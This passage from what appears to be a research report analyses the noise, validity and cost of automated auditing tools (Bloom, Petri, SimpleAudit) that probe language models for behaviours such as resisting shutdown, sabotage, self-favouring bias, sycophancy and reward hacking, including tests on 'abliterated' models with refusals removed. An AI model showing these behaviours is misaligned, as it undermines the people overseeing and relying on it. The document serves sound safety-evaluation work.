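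Rerunning a judge also added little noise in two other studies. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance from running a judge twice was about one-thirteenth of the variance between judges. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 200 responses per task ten times. The 95% intervals were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but this was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Rerun noise isn't always negligible for single transcripts either, as the 30–38% for conciseness in EVA-Bench shows.

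Rerun noise can also look smaller than it is. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score answers three times and at first found them perfectly consistent. But the service that relayed the requests had stored the first reply and returned a copy of it for 99.8% of the repeats. Checking that each reply has its own response identifier would reveal the copies.

### How judges change rankings

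A judge that is equally strict with everyone lowers all scores but leaves the differences between models intact. *CyclicJudge* estimates the offsets separately for each target, so its judge variance includes this harmless strictness as well as favouritism towards particular targets. Subtracting its published averages shows how much of the judge effect remains in a comparison:

| Judge | Claude's lead over GPT on MindEval | Gemini's lead over GPT on MT-Bench |
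|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −0.18 | 0.11 |
| Llama | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT | 0.29 | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Claude | 1.45 | 0.19 |

In the MT-Bench column, most of the judge effect cancels. The variance of the lead across judges is about 0.06, compared with 0.77 if the two models' judge variances added up. Almost all of the remaining variance comes from GPT's preference for its own answers. In the MindEval column, none of the judge effect cancels, and the size of Claude's lead depends heavily on which model is judging. As a judge, Claude scored every model except itself below the panel average.

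On MT-Bench, three different models came first depending on which of the five judges scored them. On MindEval, four judges gave the same complete ranking, and the fifth, Qwen, put GPT first. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, so a researcher cannot measure a judge's strictness once and correct for it everywhere.

In repeated subsamples of the MT-Bench data, a single randomly chosen judge picked a different winner than the panel did about half the time, and increasing the number of conversations per question from 5 to 50 did not change that rate. The panel's top two models were only 0.03 points apart, so the disagreement is less serious than the rate suggests. Pombal and colleagues compared a wider range of models. When they replaced their Claude judge with GPT-5, 60 of the 66 pairs of models kept the same order, and 57 did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

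Anand measured the part of the judge effect that doesn't cancel, the interaction between model and judge, for 42 combinations of model and prompt. With a single judge and unlimited test questions, the reliability of the scores can't rise above

(variance between models) / (variance between models + model-by-judge variance).

Reliability here is the share of variance in the models' average scores that reflects real differences between them, and 0.8 is a common minimum. On MT-Bench, adding questions could raise reliability no higher than 0.60 for a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and no higher than 0.80 for the panel's six current models alone.

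Better instructions for the judge can raise the ceiling. In a matched comparison on MT-Bench questions, Anand replaced a general 0–5 rubric with the test's original instructions, which use a 1–10 scale and include reference answers for some subjects. The ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with thirty questions fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.99, although this experiment covered only 11 systems. This format also introduced a new bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Researchers can balance this out by showing each pair in both orders.

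### Assigning judges in turn

*CyclicJudge* is named after its round-robin method. With five judges, the first scores the first conversation, the second scores the second, and so on, returning to the first judge for the sixth. Each judge scores an equal share of the conversations, so the judges' offsets cancel even though only one judge scores each conversation. If the number of conversations isn't a multiple of five, the offsets don't cancel completely, but this has little effect in a large study. The researcher has to shuffle the scenarios first, or one judge might get all the workplace scenarios, for example.

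The following standard errors come from putting GPT-5.2's MT-Bench variance components into the formulas. Each design uses 80 questions, and each standard error describes how far a score typically falls from the panel's average over all possible questions.

| Who scores | Conversations per question | Scores per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge throughout | 1 | 1 | 0.596 |
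| Judges in turn across questions | 1 | 1 | 0.126 |
| One judge throughout | 5 | 5 | 0.590 |
| A random judge for each conversation | 5 | 5 | 0.102 |
| All five judges on each conversation | 1 | 5 | 0.101 |
| Judges in turn | 5 | 5 | 0.098 |

The first two designs need the same number of conversations and scores, but having the judges take turns cuts the error by almost 80%. Among the last three designs, the round-robin is only slightly better than the other two. *CyclicJudge* reports a larger advantage on MT-Bench, 27% to 40% less variance than with randomly assigned judges, because it treats the 80 questions as fixed and leaves out the scenario term.

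*CyclicJudge* also counts only the cost of judging. To get five scores per question, its round-robin needs five conversations. Having all five judges score a single conversation is almost as precise, and could be the better choice in a probe where conversations cost more than judging.

Taking turns cancels only each judge's average offset for a given target. If a judge is strict about workplace scenarios and lenient about family ones, that difference remains as noise, which shrinks with more conversations. Self-preference also remains in the panel's average, at a fifth of its strength when the target is one of five judges. Leaving each target off its own panel would remove self-preference, but then a different set of judges would score each target. Using only models outside the comparison as judges avoids both problems.

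## What repeated runs of Bloom, SimpleAudit and Petri show

Attributing differences in scores only to scenarios, conversations and judges leaves out the auditor, whose effect can be seen only by replacing it. Researchers have done this with three auditing tools, Bloom, Petri and SimpleAudit, and have also repeated whole evaluations to see how much the results vary. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built SimpleAudit, described in *When No Benchmark Exists*, for organisations that have to choose between models when no ready-made safety test covers their language or field.

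### Repeating a whole evaluation

The published Bloom results cover 16 models and four behaviours: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown, and favouring options linked to the model itself. For each model and behaviour, Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 conversations, with Claude Opus 4.1 in every role except the target's. They report that the elicitation rate usually varied little between the three suites.

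If each conversation independently has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold, the scores of 100-conversation suites should vary by chance alone, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points. Three suites give a very poor estimate of this standard deviation. If the true value is 4.6 points, the estimate from three suites would fall between 0.7 and 8.8 points in 95% of cases, so a short error bar for one model is weak evidence that its score is stable. Pooling the variances of all 16 models would give a much better estimate, based on 48 suites per behaviour.

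In a separate experiment with five repetitions, self-preservation scores varied more than scores for delusional sycophancy or unfaithful reasoning. Gupta and colleagues say this is because GPT-5 was the judge and because longer conversations vary more. The three evaluations also differed in their targets and auditors, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either factor. However, a test of the judges supports the first explanation. Each judge scored 50 transcripts from each evaluation five times. Claude Sonnet 4's scores almost never changed, while GPT-5's scores for self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning varied a lot, especially without extended reasoning.

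*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a paper from an outside group, reports rerun noise in Petri Bloom, the rebuilt version. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 36 scenarios about self-preservation, which the researchers reused for every target. They audited one small model three times, and its average score had a standard deviation of 0.216 on the 1–10 scale. Each average covers 36 conversations, so the score of a single conversation would have a standard deviation of about 0.216 × √36 ≈ 1.3 points from run to run. With only three audits, the true standard deviation of the average could be anything from about 0.11 to 1.4. The 0.216 estimate also excludes the variation that a new set of scenarios would add.

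### Repeating a single scenario

Gupta and colleagues also ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scenarios with a very low or very high average varied little between runs, and those with an average near the middle varied most. They saw the same pattern with five slightly different versions of each of ten basic scenarios. They attribute this to small differences in the conversation, which can tip the middle scenarios either way.

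Part of the pattern comes from the scale itself, because averages near the middle allow a larger spread than averages near the ends, whatever the model does. Scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so an average of 1.2 over five runs can only come from four 1s and a 2, which have a standard deviation of 0.45. An average of 5.4 could come from 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 0.55, or from 1, 1, 5, 10 and 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5.

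A scenario with an average score near the middle of the scale can have a wide spread, but it doesn't have to. For example, a target that always objects to the warehouse rota and always gives way in the end would average about 5 with hardly any spread. The middle scenarios in Bloom did vary widely, so the tipping explanation is probably right for many of them.

The limits of the scale also make extreme targets look more repeatable than moderate ones. A researcher who estimates noise from a target that scores close to 1 will therefore plan too few conversations for a target that scores around 5.

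### Whether ten runs are enough for SimpleAudit

SimpleAudit's judge grades each conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The software averages the grades over all scenarios and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Gautam and colleagues tested SimpleAudit on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. Their targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in its normal version and an "abliterated" one, modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models with up to 122 billion parameters and were never smaller than the target. They ran every combination ten times.

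To find out how many runs a stable score needs, the researchers compared the averages of random subsets of the ten runs with the average of all ten. For the normal models, the typical gap was 8.3 points with one run and 0.9 points with nine. They conclude that scores settle within about one point by ten runs.

The gap would have shrunk like this however noisy the scores were, because the subsets come from the same ten runs as the reference. Leaving one run out to make a subset of nine moves the average by exactly one-ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average. The 0.9 is therefore 8.3 / 9, and at ten runs the gap would be zero by definition.

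If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a typical one-run gap of 8.3 points implies a standard deviation of about 11. A ten-run average then has a standard error of 11 / √10 ≈ 3.5 points, which is roughly how far it would typically be from the average of unlimited runs.

It is less clear which score this figure describes. According to an appendix, the curve measures the score for each scenario separately. If so, 3.5 points is the standard error for one scenario, and the standard error for the average of all eight would be about 3.5 / √8 ≈ 1.2 points, assuming the scenarios vary independently. The claim of about one point would then be nearly right for the overall score, though the subset method doesn't establish it. But scores were noisier in another experiment in the same paper, which used a different judge. Seven models' overall scores on the Norwegian safety scenarios had standard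 deviations of 8 to 12 points between runs, which gives a ten-run standard error of 2.5 to 3.8 points.

Gautam and colleagues want to compare models that are 5 to 20 points apart, so it matters whether the right figure is 1.2 or 3.5. With an error of 1.2, a 5-point difference is about three times its own standard error. With an error of 3.5, it is about equal to its standard error and could easily be chance.

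The example of a real purchasing decision compares two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis's advantage mostly holds up when measured against the variation between runs. The 27-billion-parameter versions scored 43.7 and 37.6, with standard deviations of about 5 over ten runs, so Borealis leads by about 2.7 standard errors. The smallest Borealis model leads by 0.8 points, which is within the variation between runs.

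These calculations cover reruns of the same scenarios, but using different scenarios can change the comparison much more. On four Norwegian sets, Qwen3.5 27B averaged 60 and Gemma 3 27B averaged 44, a gap of 16 points. On three English sets, which also covered partly different subjects, they averaged 84 and 22, a gap of 62 points. Running the Norwegian scenarios more times would have made the estimate of 16 points more precise, but it would not have shown how much larger the gap could be on other scenarios.

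### Detecting a known difference

A score can be repeatable without reflecting the target's behaviour, so both groups also tested their tools on models known to differ. Gupta and colleagues used system messages to give Claude models ten quirks, including one about animal welfare. They hid these instructions from the judge, ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its unaltered counterpart, and repeated this three times. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten quirks, all except self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often.

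For SimpleAudit, Gautam and colleagues calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a random run of the normal model scores higher than a random run of its abliterated version. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With the 122-billion-parameter model as both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three target sizes. With the 35-billion-parameter model in one or both roles, it was at least 0.89.

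These tests are useful but easy. Removing a model's refusals probably changes its answers by far more than two current models usually differ, so passing these tests doesn't show that a tool can detect a half-point difference in universalism.

Gautam and colleagues then ran the same scenarios and models through Petri 2.0. Petri's "concerning" dimension separated normal from abliterated models almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in all twelve combinations of target size, auditor and judge. Its typical one-run gap for the normal models was 0.38 points on the 1–10 scale. By the same reasoning, the standard error for one scenario over ten runs is about 0.16 points, four times the 0.04 they report for nine-run subsets.

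Most of Petri's 38 dimensions contributed little. Thirteen never registered anything, eight registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts, and three more barely changed with either abliteration or model size. The other 14 overlap heavily, and one component accounts for 53% of their variance.

Some of these 14 dimensions would also be bad safety measures. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" depended mainly on the target but didn't reliably separate normal models from abliterated ones, with AUROCs of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54. The choice of judge affected "admirable" scores at least as much as the choice of target did. Users therefore need to test each dimension they want to report.

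*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept 101 of Petri's 173 seed instructions and 8 of its 38 dimensions, choosing the dimensions partly because they showed differences between models. If a researcher picks dimensions this way and then compares the models on the same transcripts, some of the differences will be due to chance, because a chance difference makes a dimension more likely to be picked. Choosing dimensions from pilot conversations and measuring them on new ones avoids this.

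### How much of the score comes from the target

Gautam and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in SimpleAudit's scores came from the target, the auditor and the judge. They used partial η², which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. The three values needn't add up to 1.

| Targets included | Target | Auditor | Judge |
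|---|---|---|---|
| Normal and abliterated | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Normal only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Abliterated only | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The abliterated models are an extreme case, but including them raises the target's share of the variation explained by target, auditor and judge only slightly, from roughly 55% to 60%. These shares are calculated by dividing each factor's η² by 1 − η², which expresses its effect as a multiple of the unexplained variation. For the normal models, this gives about 6.1 for the target, 2.8 for the auditor and 2.2 for the judge. All three η² values are higher without the abliterated models, because less of the variation remains unexplained.

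The combined figures are odd, however, because normal and abliterated models scored very differently, and counting them as separate targets should have raised the target's η² well above 0.52. The problem is clearer with Petri's "concerning" dimension, where the target's η² is 0.81 for normal models and 0.51 for abliterated ones but only 0.20 for both together, although the auditor and judge had little effect. The combined calculation may have treated the normal and abliterated versions of each size as one target, which would leave the difference between them unexplained and produce values like these. This is only a guess, since the paper describes six separate targets.

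The results for normal models don't have this problem and are closer to an ordinary comparison. They are also less reassuring, because the auditor and judge together explain nearly as much of the variation as the target does. The largest of these models has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest, and the target's share would be lower for two similar models.

### Replacing the auditor

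To test the effect of the auditor in Bloom, Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write 50 scenarios for each of three quirks. Four models then held the conversations as auditor, and Opus 4.1 judged them all. One quirk was an instruction to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on. With GPT-5 as auditor, the target given this instruction scored on average only about 1 point higher than the unaltered model, compared with about 6 points higher with the other auditors. A researcher using only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instruction hardly worked.

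Among the auditors, Opus 4.1 best separated the altered models from the unaltered ones. It also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, which may have given it an advantage.

An auditor can also be too strong. When GPT-5 was the auditor in SimpleAudit, the scores of all the normal models fell into a narrow band, and most of the differences between them disappeared. With the 35-billion-parameter model as the judge, even replacing the 35-billion auditor with the 122-billion one made SimpleAudit worse at separating normal from abliterated models. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.89 for the smallest target and from 0.995 to 0.905 for the middle one. The stronger auditor lowered the scores of some runs of the normal models to the level of the abliterated ones, whose scores were already near the bottom of the scale and could hardly fall further.

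Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend an auditor whose ability matches that of the targets. Strong elicitation caused no problem in Bloom's test because most of the unaltered models lacked the quirk and didn't show it even when pressed harder. A probe of universalism is probably more like SimpleAudit, because most targets would defend the temps a little and most would give in to a sufficiently persuasive manager. A pilot with two or three auditors would show which one keeps the targets' scores spread across the scale.

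If an auditor lowered every target's score equally, its effect would cancel in comparisons, as much of a judge's strictness does. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, provide data that can test this. They used Petri to audit two targets in programming tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors, and averaged the scores of three judges. Sycophancy here means supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, and reward hacking means using a workaround to "complete" an impossible task. Each average covers 20 conversations:

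| Behaviour | Auditor | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 | 5.70 | 3.35 | 2.35 |
| Sycophancy | Grok 4.5 | 7.40 | 2.35 | 5.05 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 | 1.68 | 1.70 | −0.02 |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.5 | 3.85 | 4.78 | −0.93 |

Both auditors found DeepSeek more sycophantic than Grok, but the difference was twice as large when Grok was the auditor. Replacing GPT-5.6 with Grok as auditor raised DeepSeek's score by 1.70 points and lowered Grok's by 1.00, so subtracting a fixed amount for each auditor wouldn't correct the scores. The difference grew by 2.7 points, and the published intervals imply a 95% margin of about 1.7 points on that change, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Grok audited a copy of itself in half of its conversations, which may have contributed.

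GPT-5.6 elicited so little reward hacking that both targets scored close to the minimum of 1. The near-zero difference between them is therefore weak evidence that they behave alike.

The material an auditor can read also affects the scores. Slater and colleagues tested this by letting the auditor browse a real codebase for inspiration. With GPT-5.6 as auditor, DeepSeek's sycophancy score fell from 5.70 to 4.10 while Grok's rose from 3.35 to 5.00, and the clear difference between the targets disappeared. When the auditor instead received transcripts of the target taking a related test, reward hacking scores rose for all four pairs of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the abstract of the paper that introduced the test produced most of the same rise. To make an audit replicable, researchers therefore have to save the auditor's instructions and every document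 it could read.

Some auditors can't run every scenario. OpenAI's service blocked GPT-5.6 from running many of the audits on compliance with harmful requests, so Slater and colleagues left it out of that part of the analysis. If a service blocks only the most serious scenarios, the remaining conversations are no longer a random sample of the scenarios.

### Whether rankings survive a change of settings

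Many users care about which model ranks highest more than about the scores themselves. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by their bias towards options linked to themselves, and changed one of Bloom's settings at a time. They measured the agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same average rank. With m rankings, the average correlation between two of them is (mW − 1) / (m − 1), shown in the last column:

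| Setting changed | Rankings | W | p-value | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example transcripts (0 to 4) | 5 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Maximum turns (1, 2, 5 or 10) | 4 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning effort of Bloom's own models | 4 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The p-value is the probability of at least this much agreement if the rankings were random. The average W for m random rankings is 1/m rather than 0, which is 0.25 for four rankings, so 0.38 is only slightly better than chance. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the rankings are mostly robust to the number of examples and conversation length, but more sensitive to reasoning effort.

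Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model in almost every setting, which could account for nearly all of the agreement. If one of four models always comes last and the other three are in random order, W averages about 0.7. The observed values of 0.66 and 0.63 are no higher than that, so they are no evidence of a stable order among the other three models.

By the same arithmetic, W can't be lower than 0.6 when one of four models is always alone in last place. It is lower than that in the third row, so Sonnet 4.5 must have tied with another model or ranked above one at least once when the reasoning effort changed. Sonnet 4.5 was still the least biased of the four in nearly all the settings, because its lead was large. When models have closer scores, their order is likely to change with the settings.

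### Replications by other groups

Outside groups have repeated few of these experiments. No one appears to have published a replication of SimpleAudit's validation or Bloom's variance experiments, and the outside figure for Petri Bloom's noise comes from three audits of a single model.

Petri has had more outside testing, including the tests by SimpleAudit's developers. Slater and colleagues also repeated part of an experiment by Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), who had given Petri's auditor system messages, tool definitions and codebases from real use. In the original experiment, this material made the audits look much more realistic and didn't significantly change the rate of reward hacking. Slater and colleagues used the same five seed instructions with newer models and ran each one four times per condition for every auditor-target pair. The added material lowered reward hacking scores,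 on Petri's 1–10 scale, in three of the four pairs.

They then scored the same conversations with the original yes-or-no question. The scores again tended to fall, but the change was not statistically significant. The two studies are therefore compatible. A yes-or-no answer treats mild and severe cases alike, so the original experiment could have missed a real change in severity. Slater and colleagues had seen a rise after giving the auditor transcripts of the target, but it did not recur with these seed instructions, at least on the 1–10 scale.

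The set of results Anthropic published with Petri 2.0 is much larger but contains no exact repeats. Two auditors each ran all 181 seed instructions once per target, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. These scores are not independent, because each seed instruction produced six of them. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) notes a similar problem in its own 1,500 Petri audits per training method. Those audits cover 15 types of failure with 100 seed instructions each, and audits of the same type get similar scores.

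Averaging over all 181 seed instructions shows whether one of the two Petri 2.0 auditors tends to produce higher scores than the other. But when their scores differ on a particular seed instruction, the cause could be the auditor or ordinary variation between conversations. If each auditor ran even a few dozen of the seed instructions twice, researchers could distinguish between these causes.

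## What a conversation costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Providers charge for the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and in a long conversation most of the tokens come from rereading earlier turns.

### Why tokens grow with the square of the number of turns

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns, each with a 200-token message from the auditor and a 400-token reply from the target. The target has 500 tokens of instructions, and the auditor has 1,500.

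At turn t, the target reads its instructions, t messages from the auditor and t − 1 of its own replies, and then writes another reply. That comes to 500 + 600t tokens. Over n turns, the total is

target tokens = 500n + 600 × n(n + 1) / 2,

which is 136,000 for 20 turns. The auditor reads its own instructions and all the earlier turns, then writes 200 tokens:

auditor tokens = 1,700n + 600 × n(n − 1) / 2,

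or 148,000. The judge reads the finished transcript only once. With 1,500 tokens for its rubric and 500 for its verdict, it processes 14,000. The three models together process

600n² + 2,800n + 2,000 = 298,000 tokens

to produce a transcript of 12,000. The squared term accounts for 81% of the total, and a conversation of 40 turns would take 3.6 times as many tokens as one of 20.

A 40-item questionnaire that uses a fresh prompt for each item has no earlier turns to process. Each item takes 155 tokens, 150 of them in the prompt, so the whole questionnaire takes 6,200. One conversation takes about 48 times as many.

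### From tokens to money

Prompt caching makes the repeated reading much cheaper. The provider stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request begins with the same text, as each request in a conversation does. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists the prices of Claude Opus 5.5 per million tokens: $4 for input, $20 for output, $5 for storing text for five minutes and $0.20 for reading it back. If Opus 5.5 plays all three roles, the example costs:

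| Part of the conversation | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the target or auditor reads for the first time | 25,000 | $0.10 | $0.13 |
| Text they read again | 247,000 | $0.99 | $0.05 |
| The judge's input | 13,500 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Everything the three models write | 12,500 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Total | 298,000 | $1.39 | $0.48 |

Caching cuts the ratio of conversation cost to questionnaire cost from about 50 to about 17. The questionnaire costs 2.8 cents either way, because its prompts are too short to cache. On Claude Opus 5, for example, a prompt must have at least 512 tokens to be cached, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

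The questionnaire can use a different discount. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists half price for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, and all forty items can go into one batch. That brings the ratio back up to 34. Batches work poorly for conversations because each message has to wait for the previous reply, but the judging can be batched at the end.

Switching to another model changes the price of a conversation much more than it changes the ratio of that price to the questionnaire's. GPT-6.2 Sol costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for input, cached input and output, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). With Sol, the conversation costs 24 cents if storing text costs 1.25 times the input price, which is the multiple OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists for Astra. With the small GPT-6 Luna in every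 role, it would cost 1.3 cents at the prices OpenAI listed in September 2026. For all of these models, the conversation costs between 16 and 19 times as much as the questionnaire.

At Opus 5.5 prices, the 250 conversations per model in the earlier power example would cost about $120, and 250 questionnaires would cost about $7. Many research groups could afford either.

These figures leave out reasoning, which many models write before they answer and providers charge for as output. If the auditor wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each message, the conversation would cost 40 cents more, nearly doubling the total. The reasoning setting can affect cost more than the choice of model. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) reports that a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle cost 12 cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's high reasoning setting and 89 cents at its maximum.

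### Token use in SimpleAudit and Petri

Gautam and colleagues recorded an average of 422,000 tokens per SimpleAudit run. A run appears to be one pass through their eight scenarios with five turns each, or about 53,000 tokens per conversation:

| Role | Input | Output | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 139,000 | 62,000 | 48% |
| Auditor | 136,000 | 8,000 | 34% |
| Judge | 73,000 | 4,000 | 18% |

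The formulas above predict the measured inputs to within 7%. Over 40 turns, the output comes to 200 tokens per auditor message and 1,550 per target reply. With those lengths and no instructions, the formulas give inputs of 148,000, 140,000 and 70,000 tokens.

In the 20-turn example, the judge accounts for only 5% of the tokens because it reads the transcript once, while the other two models reread it at every turn. The judge's share is larger in SimpleAudit because the conversations are short.

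The target uses more tokens than the auditor in Gautam and colleagues' figures, although they call the auditor the dominant cost driver. At Opus 5.5 prices without caching, the target would account for 63% of the bill because it writes most of the output. But the auditor is the largest cost that a researcher can choose, since the research question determines the target.

Petri used 717,000 tokens per run on the same scenarios, 1.7 times as many as SimpleAudit. Its auditor used 467,000 of them, 3.2 times as many as SimpleAudit's auditor, because it plans its moves and works with tools. Its target used only about half as many as SimpleAudit's target. Half of Petri's tokens were cached text, so the difference in price could be smaller, or Petri could even be cheaper, depending on how much of SimpleAudit's input a provider would also cache.

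Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* says the auditor typically uses the most tokens and gives two main ways to control cost. These are limiting the number of turns and using compaction, which shortens the history when it becomes too long for the auditor but loses some detail. Meridian Labs warns that running all of Petri's ready-made scenarios takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", and suggests starting with about five. With the message lengths of the example and Opus 5.5 in every role, 170 conversations of 30 turns would cost about $130 with caching and $480 without, excluding any reasoning.

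Inspect, the evaluation software that Petri runs on, can also cap the time, tokens or money spent on each conversation, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. A cap on tokens or money ends the longest conversations early, and these may be the ones where the target and the auditor disagreed most. Reaching a limit doesn't produce an error, so researchers have to check how many conversations the limit cut short.

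### The cost of people's time

Building an evaluation by hand often means constructing environments, running models, reading transcripts and combining the results. Anthropic says Petri automates much of this, but someone still has to check the scenarios and read at least some of the transcripts.

By Anthropic's rule of thumb, a token is about three-quarters of a word, so a 12,000-token transcript has about 9,000 words. At 250 words a minute, reading it takes 36 minutes. If the reader earns $40 an hour, the reading costs $24, fifty times what the conversation cost to run. Reading a tenth of 250 transcripts would take 15 hours and cost $600, compared with $120 to run all 250 conversations.

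Scenarios can take even longer. Gautam and colleagues advise organisations to have local experts review them for missing risks and fit with local policy, then to run them, read the transcripts and the worst failures, and revise. They treat a revised set as a new instrument whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. It is therefore cheaper to finish revising on a small pilot than to discover a badly written scenario after the main run.

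### How many conversations to run per scenario

A researcher with a fixed budget can write more scenarios or run more conversations from each. Let C_s be the cost of a new scenario and C_c the cost of a conversation, including judging and any reading. With n scenarios and m conversations from each, the budget is

B = n × (C_s + m × C_c).

Let V_s be the scenario variance and V_c the conversation variance, here including the noise in the judge's score. The variance of the average is

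Var = (V_s + V_c / m) / n.

This leaves out the judge's overall strictness, which neither kind of spending reduces. Multiplying the two equations removes n:

Var × B = C_s V_s + C_c V_c + m C_c V_s + C_s V_c / m.

Since B is fixed, the best m is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Only the last two terms depend on m. Their product is the same for every m, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

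m = √[(C_s / C_c) × (V_c / V_s)].

If a scenario costs four times as much as a conversation and the conversation variance is twice the scenario variance, m = √(4 × 2) ≈ 2.8, or about 3. The next table shows the options for a budget of $420, with conversations at $0.50, scenarios at $2, a scenario variance of 1 and a conversation variance of 2:

| Conversations per scenario | Scenarios | Total conversations | Standard error |
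|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168 | 168 | 0.134 |
| 2 | 140 | 280 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 120 | 360 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 105 | 420 | 0.120 |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 0.141 |

With a fixed budget, running ten conversations per scenario produces the most data but the least precise result. Running two, three or four conversations per scenario works almost equally well, so rough guesses at the costs and variances are enough for planning.

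Since m has to be a whole number, m conversations per scenario are better than m + 1 whenever the product under the square root is below m(m + 1). One conversation per scenario is therefore best if the product is below 2. The product is zero when new scenarios are free, and they are nearly free when a model writes them. A 1,000-token scenario costs 2 cents in output at Opus 5.5 prices, compared with 48 cents for the conversation.

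Suppose instead that people write the scenarios, that each takes two hours, or $80, and that the conversation variance is again twice the scenario variance. If nobody reads the transcripts, each conversation costs $0.48 and the formula gives 18 conversations per scenario. If somebody reads all of them, each conversation costs about $24.50 and the formula gives only 3. A researcher who leaves out reading time would plan far too many conversations per scenario.

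The same reasoning gives the number of judge scores to collect per conversation:

k = √[(cost of the conversation without judging / cost of one score) × (residual variance / conversation variance)],

where the conversation variance no longer includes the judge's noise. In the cached example, the conversation costs 41 cents without judging and each score costs 6. If the two variances are equal, k is about 2.5. Two or three scores per transcript, ideally from different judges, are therefore a sensible purchase.

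### When to repeat a scenario anyway

Even if scenarios are free, a researcher needs both variances to use the formula, and one conversation per scenario can't separate them. A pilot with two conversations from each of a few dozen scenarios is enough for a rough estimate of both.

A researcher can also run out of distinct scenarios. There may be only so many ways to put absent workers' interests at risk in a warehouse, and a model asked for its five-hundredth scenario may well reword its twentieth. Repeats then reduce only the conversation part of the error. If the researcher only wants to know about those particular scenarios, as when testing an update against a fixed set, the scenario variance drops out and repeats reduce all of the remaining sampling error.

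Sometimes only one scenario matters. A company that will use an assistant to draw up rotas may want to know how often the assistant gives in to exactly this manager. The whole budget then goes into repeating that scenario.

Petri has a single option that repeats every scenario, and by default it averages the scores across repeats. It can instead keep only the highest score, but then the quantity being measured depends on the number of repeats. If 10% of conversations from a scenario reach a given threshold, the highest of five scores reaches it 41% of the time and the highest of ten reaches it 65% of the time.

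Petri can also save money by storing models' replies and reusing them when an identical request comes in. Repeated runs can then return copies of an earlier reply instead of new ones, as happened with Anand's judges. Prompt caching avoids this because the model still writes a new reply each time.

### What shorter conversations lose

Halving the number of turns saves more than half of the tokens, but with caching it saves only about half of the money. For the same example at Opus 5.5 prices:

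| Turns | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31,000 | $0.18 | $0.13 |
| 10 | 90,000 | $0.46 | $0.24 |
| 20 | 298,000 | $1.39 | $0.48 |
| 40 | 1,074,000 | $4.69 | $1.03 |

With caching, the price of a conversation rises almost in proportion to its length, because new text and output make up most of the bill. Simula's *SimpleAudit* page similarly estimates $3 to $6 for 24 scenarios with five turns each, and $6 to $12 with ten turns each.

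If scenarios are free, shortening conversations to ten turns lets a researcher run twice as many for the same money, which cuts the standard error by 29%. This increases statistical power only if the difference between the models shrinks by less than 29%.

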